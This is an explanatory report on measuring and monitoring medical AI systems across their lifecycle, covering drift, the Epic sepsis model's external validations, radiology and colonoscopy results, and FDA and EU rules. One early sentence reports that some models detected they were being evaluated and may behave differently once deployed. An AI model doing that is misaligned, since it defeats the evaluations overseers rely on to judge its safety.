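# Measuring, evaluating and monitoring AI risk across the lifecycle, before and after deployment

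## What lifecycle safety management is

Lifecycle safety management means controlling the risks of an AI system from design to withdrawal, and using what people learn from its operation to correct the design and the tests. The rules and evidence for it are most developed in medicine, where AI systems analyze scans, estimate a patient's risk of dying, or alert nurses to a coming infection.

Lifecycle safety management is needed because a test before launch covers one version of the system, one set of data and one way of using it, and all three change. Manufacturers release new versions. The data change as patients grow older, laboratories buy new equipment and doctors adopt new treatments. Staff start to rely on the output more than they did in the trial, stop reading it, or use it for patients it was never tested on. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and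 medical devices, says in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) that manufacturers test many AI-enabled devices mainly on past records or against fixed benchmarks. The agency says such tests give a baseline but "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments".

Generative systems, which produce text or images, add a further difficulty because their output can differ between runs on the same input, as Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently once deployed. Rao and colleagues still consider tests before launch valuable, and call for repeated testing afterwards to complement them.

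Three parties share the work. The manufacturer designs the system and states its intended use, which covers the purpose, patients, users and setting it is meant for. The deployer, such as a hospital, uses the system. The regulator decides whether the manufacturer may sell it and on what terms. Each has information that the others lack. The manufacturer knows how it built the system but may never learn what happened to the patients, while the hospital has the patients' records but often cannot inspect the software. The regulator sees many products, so it can recognise a fault that has already appeared in a competitor's device.

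### The steps

Lifecycle safety management has seven steps, and each produces something used in the next. The example here is an imaginary hospital system that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

1. Harm analysis. The manufacturer and the hospital list what could go wrong, for whom and how badly. The system might miss a case, or raise so many false alarms that nurses stop answering them. The product is a ranked list of harms.
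2. Limits. For each harm they choose a quantity and a value that it must not cross: the system must catch at least 85 of every 100 sepsis cases, say, with no more than two false alarms per ward per shift. These limits tell the people who plan the studies what to measure and how precisely.
3. Evaluation studies. Researchers test the system on patients who played no part in its development, and then at the hospital itself. They hand over a verdict on each limit and a baseline, together with a record of the patients and conditions behind it.
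4. Launch. The hospital puts a stated version into service, with stated settings, for stated patients. That record lets staff trace a later change in the figures to its source.
5. Monitoring. Staff keep measuring the same quantities in live use and compare them with the limits and the baseline. When a figure crosses a limit, they pass the case on.
6. Response. Someone with the authority to act finds the cause, and meanwhile restricts the system or switches it off if patients are at risk. The product is a diagnosis: a software fault, a changed patient population, a misunderstanding among users.
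7. Update. The manufacturer changes the software, or the hospital changes the alarm threshold or the training of its staff. The altered system then goes back to the first step, because a change that cures one fault can introduce another.

Other authors divide the lifecycle differently. The FDA's paper *Artificial Intelligence & Medical Products* (2024) describes an iterative process that runs from design through data preparation, model development, evaluation and deployment to monitoring and maintenance. The legal scholar Solaiman (2025), in *From Bench to Bedside*, uses only three phases: research and development, market approval, and use in practice. The handovers between phases matter more than the number of phases. If a hospital monitors a system without having set limits, nobody has to act on the results. If it sets limits without a baseline, it cannot tell whether the system has deteriorated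 or was never good enough.

### Where the idea came from

Drug regulators were the first to organise systematic monitoring after approval, in response to the disaster caused by the drug thalidomide. In 1961 an Australian doctor, McBride, wrote to *The Lancet* that as many as 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide in pregnancy had malformations, compared with about 1.5% of babies normally. Britain introduced its Yellow Card, a standard form for reporting suspected drug reactions, in 1964, and the World Health Organization (WHO) started an international monitoring programme with ten member countries in 1968, as Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues (2018) recount in *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*.

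Such reporting would have been necessary even with better trials. The Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007), written at the FDA's request after a series of drug withdrawals, explained that trials test a drug on carefully selected patients in controlled settings, while the approved drug reaches a far wider range of people, some of whom take it for years and alongside other drugs. Approval is therefore not a "lifetime guarantee of safety and efficacy". The report recommended a "lifecycle approach to drug risk and benefit", and said that the concept was not new but had been implemented in a limited and fragmented way at best.

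The part of the idea that concerns redesign came from medical devices. In *Impact of the Regulatory Framework on Medical Device Development and Innovation*, Feigal notes that a drug such as penicillin will always be the same, whereas engineers keep redesigning a device and may replace it with a new generation within a year. A long study of the current model is then of little use for judging the one on sale when the study ends. But the best safety information about a new model may come from how its predecessors performed in use. Feigal, a former head of the FDA's device centre, also admits that it was not uncommon for reviewers to assess new products without looking at how similar ones had fared on the market.

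The centre's remedy was the "total product life cycle". In 2000 it began to create programmes that combined review before sale, surveillance after sale and enforcement, starting with laboratory diagnostics. The *CDRH External Science Review* (2001), written by an outside panel, endorsed the plan to consider products "from concept to obsolescence". The centre as a whole did not move from departments built around stages to teams built around types of product until 2019, according to the FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle for Medical Devices*. The WHO applied the same idea to AI in health in 2023. Solaiman objects that the WHO's version remains technical and gives patients no route to redress. This objection concerns the version's scope and does not challenge its sequence of steps.

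Software engineers independently developed a similar approach. Rao and colleagues write that by 2008 engineers were settling on "DevOps", which builds automated tests and monitoring into the whole process of delivering software. "MLOps" later extended it to machine learning. These tools are quick and cheap to run, but they cover only a small part of what advanced AI systems require.

### Measurement, evaluation and monitoring

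People use the words "measurement", "evaluation" and "monitoring" loosely, and the differences have practical consequences. Measurement means obtaining a number, for example that a system flagged 85% of the sepsis cases in a test set. Evaluation means judging that number against a purpose. Under US rules, as Feigal describes them, the purpose affects how much evidence a test needs. A test that indicates the outlook for someone already known to have breast cancer falls into the middle risk class, and past observational data may be enough to support it. If doctors rely on the same test alone to choose a treatment, it moves into the highest class and would probably need a prospective clinical trial, even though its error rates are the same.

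Monitoring means repeating measurement and evaluation while the system is in use. Rao and colleagues define it more broadly, as any type of measurement after a system has gone into at least partial operation, so a single field study would count. Repetition is essential for safety because detecting a trend requires more than one measurement.

### The basic measures

Most of the medical systems discussed in the literature flag some patients and not others. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged. Doctors and nurses see only the alarm and want to know how likely it is to be right. That likelihood is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

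PPV depends on how common the condition is, which statisticians call its prevalence:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and examines 1,000 patients in each of two hospitals.

| | Hospital A: 10% ill | Hospital B: 1% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 10 |
| Ill patients flagged | 90 | 9 |
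| Well patients | 900 | 990 |
| Well patients flagged | 90 | 99 |
| PPV | 90 of 180, or 50% | 9 of 108, or about 8% |

Half of the alarms in hospital A are false, compared with eleven out of twelve in hospital B, although both hospitals use the same software with the same error rates. A manufacturer that reports only sensitivity and specificity has therefore not told a hospital how many false alarms to expect.

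The same effect occurred nationally in the health service for US military veterans, which scores more than five million patients for their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the scores for 2016 to 2020 with the original formula and treated the top tenth as high-risk. Over that period the share of patients with the outcome fell from 3.8% to 3.0% and PPV fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, while sensitivity stayed at about 48%. Because the outcome became rarer and the cut-off still flagged a tenth of patients, sensitivity would have had to rise to about 62% to keep PPV at its old level. The decline came with the pandemic. The researchers found no significant deterioration between the 2016 and 2018 scores, so a system does not necessarily get worse every year.

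Overall accuracy, the share of all patients whom a system classifies correctly, barely changed in the veterans' data. It is a poor measure of performance when a condition is rare. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that a model can score well by classifying everyone as healthy. In hospital B, such a model would be 99% accurate but miss every patient with the condition.

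Two further measures apply to systems that give a risk score. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the system ranks a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated system, about 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk have the event. Because AUROC depends only on ranking, a fault that halved every predicted risk would leave it unchanged, but a doctor who treats above a fixed risk would miss many patients. Kolla and colleagues found a milder version of this problem, with a stable AUROC but poor calibration among the patients at highest predicted risk, for whom decisions matter most.

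### Three kinds of drift

The veterans' formula had fixed coefficients, but its performance changed because the conditions around it did. Such changes are called drift, and they can occur in the inputs, in how common the condition is, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Dolin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift by what changes and what stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but patients with the same inputs have the same risk as before. A hospital that begins to serve an older district will see more patients aged over 80, but an 80-year-old with given test results is no more likely to fall ill than last year. A model that had learned the right risk for every kind of patient would stay calibrated, but models have usually learned least about the patients who were rare in their training data, and those patients may now be common.

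In label shift, the condition becomes more or less common, but the characteristics of patients with and without it stay the same. Influenza in winter is the standard example. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC don't change, but PPV does, as it did between hospitals A and B. Calibration also worsens, because the same fever and cough are more likely to mean influenza in January than in July. If the developer knows the old and new prevalence, they can correct the predicted probabilities without retraining the model.

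Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. For example, when a new guideline improves treatment, patients with the same symptoms as before do better than the model predicts. The system can also cause the change. If a high readmission score brings a patient extra care, and the care works, the records will show a high-scoring patient who stayed well. A model retrained on those records may wrongly predict that such patients are not at risk.

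Real events often involve more than one of these kinds of shift. Dolin and colleagues classify a new laboratory test for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage, as covariate shift because its readings are not comparable with the old ones. But if the same reading now corresponds to a different risk, the relation between input and outcome has changed as well. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives the pandemic as an example of concept drift in models that forecast hospital occupancy, since people with milder illness stayed away, but their absence also changed the mix of patients. Among the veterans, 19 inputs shifted markedly while the outcome became rarer.

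Terminology also varies. The FDA treats "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as synonyms. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* adds "setting drift" for the mismatch that arises when a model moves to a new hospital, even if nothing has changed over time. It is useful to check which kind of change a monitoring plan can detect, because the data needed differ. Hospitals can detect covariate shift from the model's inputs alone, which they have immediately. To confirm concept drift, they need each patient's verified outcome, which takes at least three months to arrive for a 90-day risk score.

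## How real-world performance compares with premarket results

Epic Systems, a US company that stores more than 325 million patient records, trains prediction models on data from a small number of hospitals and then offers them to its customers. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) gathered 22 studies in which researchers had tested these models on more than 2.3 million other patients at 34 sites. They pooled the AUROCs for each model and compared them with Epic's figures, a direct test of whether the models do as well in hospitals as in Epic's own studies.

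| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUROC | Pooled AUROC elsewhere | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
| Sepsis | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| End of life | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | one study only |

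The deterioration index, which warns that a patient may soon need intensive care or die, scored almost the same in 542,983 hospital stays as at Epic's three test sites. The model for death in intensive care also scored close to Epic's figure, though only one study, of 63,775 patients at the Mayo Clinic, had tested it. The readmission model scored slightly below Epic's figure on average, but above it at Duke Raleigh Hospital.

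Epic's sepsis model is the clearest failure, because it performed below the company's reported range at all 11 sites. However, nine of those sites come from a single study, so they were evaluated with the same methods.

The end-of-life result is harder to interpret. The largest test, on 215,731 people aged 65 or older, gave 0.82. The other two covered only patients with cancer, 2,154 in all, and gave 0.73 and 0.71. Ranking is harder when everyone is seriously ill, because there are no healthy people whom the model can easily rank as low risk. When studies disagree strongly, the pooling method that Patel and colleagues used gives small studies almost as much weight as large ones, and this pulled the average down to 0.76. That average is 0.13 below Epic's figure, but the result for older people in general is only 0.07 below it.

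### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic’s sepsis prediction model*. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had evaluated it adequately.

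*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019, and found an AUROC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%), but only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, two-thirds of the total. Of the 843 it identified, 660 had received antibiotics promptly anyway, so the alert might have helped the other 183.

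Much of the disagreement with Epic's figures concerned what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted the cases hospitals billed as sepsis and timed onset by the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model built on such data predicts when doctors will recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals and patients. Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

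The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later analysis of how the model's accuracy depended on when it made its predictions. The researchers studied 77,000 adults in hospital, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.87 when they included predictions from every stage of the stay, 0.62 when they kept only those made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they kept only those made before treatment began. The model had apparently drawn on tests and treatments that doctors ordered because they already suspected sepsis, and alerts based on that information come too late to be of much use.

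In May 2025, 125 healthcare organisations were still running the first version and 78 were running its successor, according to Epic figures reported in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes the only study to suggest that the alerts help patients, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced them. That study compared periods before and after the change and identified patients through billing codes. If staff became more watchful for sepsis and recorded milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even if the alerts had prevented no deaths.

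### How much of a gap comes from measurement

Dutta and colleagues ran the second version of Epic's model silently on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system. They kept the model and the patients the same and changed only the definition of sepsis, to isolate its effect.

| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | PPV at a balanced cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
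| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The 0.09 spread in AUROC is nearly as large as the gap between the first model's pooled result (0.65) and the bottom of Epic's range (0.76). The definitions also rank differently on AUROC and PPV. SEP-1 gives the best AUROC but a lower PPV than Sepsis-3, partly because it counts fewer than half as many cases.

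Results for the first model show a similar pattern. Dutta and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.63 from Wong's study, 0.77 from one that used Sepsis-3, and 0.83 from one that used diagnostic codes. The two higher figures lie within Epic's range, and neither of those studies is among the three that Patel and colleagues pooled. The three results come from different hospitals, so the definition of sepsis cannot explain all of the difference. The study that reported 0.77 also took place in an emergency department, where sepsis is easier to detect.

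The choice of patients has an even larger effect. About two-thirds of the Mass General Brigham visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis. Such people are easy to rank below sicker patients. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89. Comparing 0.89 with a figure for admitted patients only, such as Wong's 0.63, would therefore overstate how much the newer model had improved.

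Researchers must also decide what to count as one prediction. A model that scores patients every 15 minutes produces nearly 200 scores for a patient who stays two days. In a patient-level analysis, researchers keep one score per hospital stay, usually the highest. In a prediction-level analysis, they judge scores throughout the stay by whether sepsis followed within a set number of hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports both analyses for the same 31,951 stays. At patient level, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alarms for each true one. At prediction level, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was about 4%, or about 24 false alarms for each true one.

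The patient-level method inflates a model's measured performance in two ways. First, for patients with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues kept only the highest score from the eight hours before onset, so if a patient set off a false alarm on Monday and developed sepsis on Thursday, the false alarm was not counted. Second, patients without sepsis had little time to set off a false alarm because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

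Prediction-level results have their own weakness because they depend on the time window the researchers choose. The effect of switching methods also varies. At Mass General Brigham, where researchers also looked eight hours ahead, the AUROC fell only from 0.89 to 0.84. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the range across the four health systems fell from 0.82–0.92 to 0.75–0.85. Measurement alone can create a gap of 0.05 to 0.24, so a reader who sees two AUROCs for the same model needs to check the unit of analysis before looking for a clinical explanation.

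### Brain bleeds and fractures

Radiology software also seems to perform worse in use, even though its target is more stable than a sepsis alarm's because experts can look at a scan again and agree on what it shows. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of programs that look for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. For commercial products, sensitivity was 7.7 percentage points lower in clinical use than in validation studies, a relative fall of 8.1%. Together, these figures imply that sensitivity fell from about 95% to 87%, so a hospital would miss roughly 13 bleeds in 100 instead of the expected five. Specificity fell by 3.2 percentage points. Sensitivity fell most, by 13.4 percentage points, for epidural bleeds, which lie between the skull and the brain's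 outer covering.

These figures come from comparing groups of studies, so differences between products and patients may account for part of the fall. The review also contains inconsistencies, such as giving the change in specificity for research algorithms as minus 0.020 but calling it an increase. The direction of the result is more credible than its exact size. Even a single vendor's results vary by more than the average fall. The review lists sensitivities of 68%, 87% and 89% for Aidoc's bleed detector in three studies.

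*Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, a review by Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues (2026), seems to show a larger gap. It pooled results from 44 studies and found a sensitivity of 77% for commercial products and 88% for algorithms not on sale. Specificity was almost equal, at 93% and 92%. The comparison does not support the conclusion that products do worse than research prototypes, or that they deteriorate once on the market.

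The main problem is that the commercial products and the research algorithms were tested on different kinds of data. Every test of a commercial product used external data, meaning scans from outside the group that developed the algorithm, while many of the research algorithms were tested on scans from their developers' own hospitals. Across the review, sensitivity was 94% on internal data and 85% on external data. The products also had a harder task, because all three commercial tools in the pooled comparison look for spine fractures, where sensitivity was lowest (82%), while the research algorithms also covered ribs, skulls and pelvises. A fair test would run both kinds of software on the same scans of the same bones.

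The review also does not compare any product with its own premarket results, but it shows how much one product's performance can vary between hospitals. In four studies of Aidoc's tool for detecting neck fractures, sensitivity ranged from 55% to 90%.

### Colonoscopy in trials and in routine practice

In the studies so far, researchers scored the software by itself. AI-assisted colonoscopy lets researchers compare doctors using AI in randomised trials with doctors using it in ordinary work. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The software marks suspicious spots on the live video. The usual measure of success is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

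A meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials, summarised in *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, found that the software raised this rate from 36.7% to 44.7%, a relative gain of 21% (95% confidence interval 15% to 28%). The gain was smaller for advanced neoplasia, which includes cancers and the adenomas most likely to become cancer. Its detection rose from 11.5% to 12.7%, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. The American College of Physicians' *AI-assisted colonoscopy does not improve detection of advanced neoplasias* (2024) reports no difference in the average number of advanced growths found per examination.

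Results from routine practice are weaker than those from trials. MDedge's *Computer aided colonoscopy falls short real world practice* describes a meta-analysis of eight non-randomised studies with 9,782 patients. Doctors found adenomas in 44% of examinations with the software and 38% without it. The relative gain was 11%, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from a 3% loss to a 28% gain, a range that includes the 21% gain seen in the trials. The studies therefore leave open whether the benefit carries over to routine practice.

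Two randomised trials in everyday care found only small differences in detection rates with and without the software. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* covered 497 patients at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, and the detection rate was 38.4% with the software and 37.7% without. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* covered 914 patients, and the rates were 34.5% with the software and 32.9% without. Both trials were small for measuring such differences. A simple calculation from the first trial's published figures shows that its results are compatible with anything from a loss of about eight percentage points to a gain of about nine.

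If the benefit does shrink, user behaviour is a plausible reason. Doctors in a trial know that researchers are watching, and they can't be kept from knowing when the software is on, so they may look harder when it is. In MDedge, the eight-study team calls this operator bias. In ordinary work, doctors use the software as they please. The Hospitalist's *Jury is still out on CADe* reports the team's suggestion that the missing benefit may reflect too little use or a lack of effect. Researchers cannot tell which without records of how often doctors switched the software on and followed its prompts.

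Some centres reproduce the trial results. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* matched patients examined with AI at one centre to similar patients examined without it during the same period, and found a benefit. Differences between products may contribute to the mixed record. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combined 48 randomised trials and found a relative gain of 15% for one system and 26% for another.

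### Patients, equipment and workflow

Apart from measurement and user behaviour, the cause of a gap with the best evidence is differences between patients. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 encounters. The first sepsis model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 in the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 in the two with the least sepsis. Prevalence alone does not change an AUROC, so the cause must be something that accompanies it, probably the larger number of very ill patients who resemble sepsis cases but do not have sepsis. Nine hospitals are too few to show which feature matters most.

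Prevalence affects how many alerts are false alarms. Two Michigan studies used the same alert threshold for the sepsis model and obtained almost the same AUROC, 0.63 and 0.62. The PPV was 12% in the study where 6.6% of patients had sepsis and 8% in the study where 4.9% did.

The effect of equipment is harder to isolate, because a new hospital usually brings new scanners and new patients together. *Artificial Intelligence in Prostate MRI* (Bolocan, Mitoi and colleagues, 2025) describes how several causes combined at a US cancer centre, where an algorithm's specificity fell from 81% in validation to 50% in use. The false alarms overwhelmed the biopsy service, and the centre abandoned the system after five months. An investigation found that the algorithm had learned image artefacts peculiar to the training sites, and that the developers had selected the validation images for quality. Cancer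 was also present in 45% of the validation cases but only 25% of the clinic's. Lower prevalence reduces PPV but not specificity, so the artefacts or the image selection would have to explain the fall in specificity. A single case in a narrative review can't show how often such failures happen.

Workflow can change measured performance even when the software and patients stay the same. Many hospitals let staff mute an alarm for some hours after it sounds, to avoid repeated warnings. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the prediction-level AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. An early false alarm would trigger the mute, and the patient could then develop sepsis while the alarm was off. A developer who tests the raw scores will not see this effect, because it comes from a setting the hospital chooses.

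These causes call for different remedies, so it helps to separate them before attributing the gap to the model. A hospital can first recalculate its results using the vendor's definition, patient group and unit of analysis. If the gap closes, the hospital and the vendor were measuring different things, and the hospital still has to decide which measure matters for its patients. If the gap remains, the hospital can compare results across wards, patient types and scanners. If a problem appears only after staff see the output, the cause is probably workflow or user behaviour.

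### Does AI generally do worse in practice?

All six Epic tools with a published vendor figure scored lower elsewhere, although two by only 0.01. The brain-bleed review and the difference between internal and external data in the fracture review suggest the same pattern. A hospital therefore has good reason to treat a developer's figure as optimistic. The shortfall ranges from almost nothing to a near-total loss of usefulness, and no study provides a correction that a buyer could apply to every product.

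The reason for the lower performance is also unsettled. Patel and colleagues suggest that the models may fit their development data too closely, that the patients may differ, or that conditions may have changed over time. They also mention differences in alert thresholds, but these cannot explain a lower AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. The developer's test and the later ones usually differ in several ways at once, so comparing them rarely identifies a single cause.

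The pooled averages are also poor guides to any one hospital. I², the share of variation between studies' results beyond what chance would produce, was at least 93% for each of the five Epic models with more than one study. With hundreds of thousands of patients, even small differences between hospitals give a high I², so the range of results is more informative. Results for the deterioration model ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, with some sites well below Epic's figure and others above it, even though the average almost matches it. Results from seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system alone ranged from 0.72 to 0.85.

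Publication bias adds further uncertainty. Patel and colleagues warn that researchers may be less likely to publish unfavourable results, or to report an AUROC when they do, and their review excluded studies without one. If so, the true averages are lower and the gap is wider than it looks. Hospitals that test a tool and decide not to buy it may also never publish their results. The bias could also run the other way, because a paper showing that a widely used product fails is more striking than one showing that it performs as advertised. The review does not establish which effect is stronger. Most of its studies also did not report calibration, so it is unclear whether the predicted risks were accurate at the hospitals where the tools still ranked patients well.

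## What medical regulators require and how far it is done

A developer's figures are a poor guide to how well an AI system will work in a particular hospital, so someone has to measure its performance there. US law requires manufacturers to report injuries and correct faults, but for most AI devices it does not require a plan for measuring accuracy after sale. EU law requires device manufacturers to have a monitoring plan and will add duties specific to AI in August 2028. Inspectors in the Netherlands and Switzerland found that many makers of low-risk devices had inadequate plans or none. About four in ten US hospitals that used machine learning in 2024 did not report monitoring it after launch.

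### US device law

The FDA classifies medical devices as low risk (Class I), moderate risk (Class II) or high risk (Class III). Manufacturers in every class must register with the agency, report certain harmful events and follow documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting their products (a quality system). The evidence they must provide before sale depends on the device's class and on whether a similar product already exists (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026).

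Most AI devices are in Class II and reach the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and tested performance to one already on sale. If a low- or moderate-risk device has no such predecessor, the manufacturer files a De Novo request instead, and the FDA then defines a new device type with its own requirements. Class III devices need premarket approval (PMA), for which the manufacturer must produce clinical evidence. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices since 1995, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology.

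All three routes rely on an assessment at one point in time and on the assumption that the device will stay largely the same. A manufacturer that wants to change the device generally has to apply again, unless the FDA has already authorised the change in a predetermined change control plan.

Hospitals have few duties under device law. They must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but they do not have to measure how accurate it is.

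### The 2025 draft guidance

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The FDA uses "must" for binding duties that already exist in its regulations and "should" for its own non-binding recommendations.

| Stage | What manufacturers must do | What the FDA recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Analyse risks and validate the design under a quality system | Consider how users could misunderstand the output |
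| Before sale | Obtain clearance or approval where the class requires it | Test on data from sites that played no part in development, and report results by patient group, site and equipment |
| In use | Report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, and correct faults | Follow a plan for measuring performance and the causes of change |
| Update | Apply again for significant changes that no authorised plan covers | Prepare updates and corrective actions in advance, and tell users what monitoring has found |

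The FDA recommends a monitoring plan and can require one for some products. In a De Novo decision, it can make a plan a "special control", a requirement for every device of the new type, including those later cleared through a 510(k). It can also make a plan a condition of premarket approval. It generally does not require one for other 510(k) devices, which are the majority.

The FDA expects manufacturers to include the monitoring plan in their quality systems, which its reviewers don't usually check when they assess a 510(k). A manufacturer could therefore have a thorough plan that reviewers never see, or have no plan without reviewers noticing.

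The draft describes what a good plan might contain. The manufacturer would explain how it will collect and analyse data to detect changes in performance, and how it will judge their effect on safety. It would also watch for likely causes:

- changes in patients' characteristics or in how common the disease is
- shifts in the input data
- corrupted data, such as missing values or duplicate records
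- changes in who uses the device and how.

The monitoring section gives no minimum frequency, sample size or level of deterioration that should prompt action, so two manufacturers could follow it and produce plans of very different strength.

The FDA gives good reasons not to rely on users to notice problems. If a device works with little human involvement, nobody may be looking closely at its output. If a device predicts a future event, the doctor who sees the prediction may not be the one who later sees the patient. The first doctor then never learns that the prediction was wrong, and the second may not know that there was one.

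The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, and it will not be binding even when final. It was on the second-tier "B-list" in the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, but finalising it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, which runs for 12 months from October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The FDA has also announced that it will write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in all official documents (*FDA to refer to AI as 'super intelligence' going forward*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists), so the final version may be hard to find by its old title.

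In its 2025 request for public comment, the FDA asked for practical details that the draft lacks. Its six groups of questions to manufacturers, hospitals and others covered performance measures, monitoring methods, data sources, triggers for action, user behaviour and barriers to implementation. For example, it asked respondents how they define a decline in performance and what prompts them to investigate further. The agency wanted methods already in large-scale clinical use, and said the request was neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. Comments closed on December 1, 2025. The questions suggest that the FDA did not yet have a standard it was ready to impose.

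The FDA may also lack the powers it needs. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress told the agency to report within 90 days of the fiscal 2026 appropriations on whether it needs new legal authority to oversee AI devices after deployment. In 2024, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had recommended a broader review of the FDA's powers. Others think existing law is flexible enough.

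### Software outside US device law

The FDA has no authority over software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded from that definition software for hospital administration, general wellness, electronic patient records, and the storage or display of certain data. It also excluded some decision-support software, provided that it advises a health professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

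This last condition is difficult to apply to machine learning. A program that displays a published guideline beside the patient's test results can meet it easily, but one that displays only a risk score from an undisclosed model gives the doctor little to review. The FDA has recently relaxed its guidance on decision-support and wellness software, so developers using an older analysis should check it against the current version.

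Software excluded from FDA oversight can still perform badly. Epic's tool for predicting missed appointments, which did much worse in outside tests than in the company's own, would probably count as administrative software. If the tool wrongly predicts that patients will miss their appointments and a clinic double-books them, they may wait longer for care, but the FDA would have no role in correcting the problem.

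No single body oversees an AI system from development to use, but other authorities cover some of what the FDA does not. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the federal office for health IT sets transparency rules for predictive tools in certified record systems, while the Medicare and Medicaid agency influences hospitals through payment and quality rules. The Federal Trade Commission acts against deceptive claims, and some states have their own laws.

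### European Union

The EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) already requires manufacturers of AI medical devices to monitor them after sale according to a written plan. The EU AI Act will add duties for "high-risk" systems. An AI medical device counts as high-risk if the MDR requires a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products, to examine it before sale.

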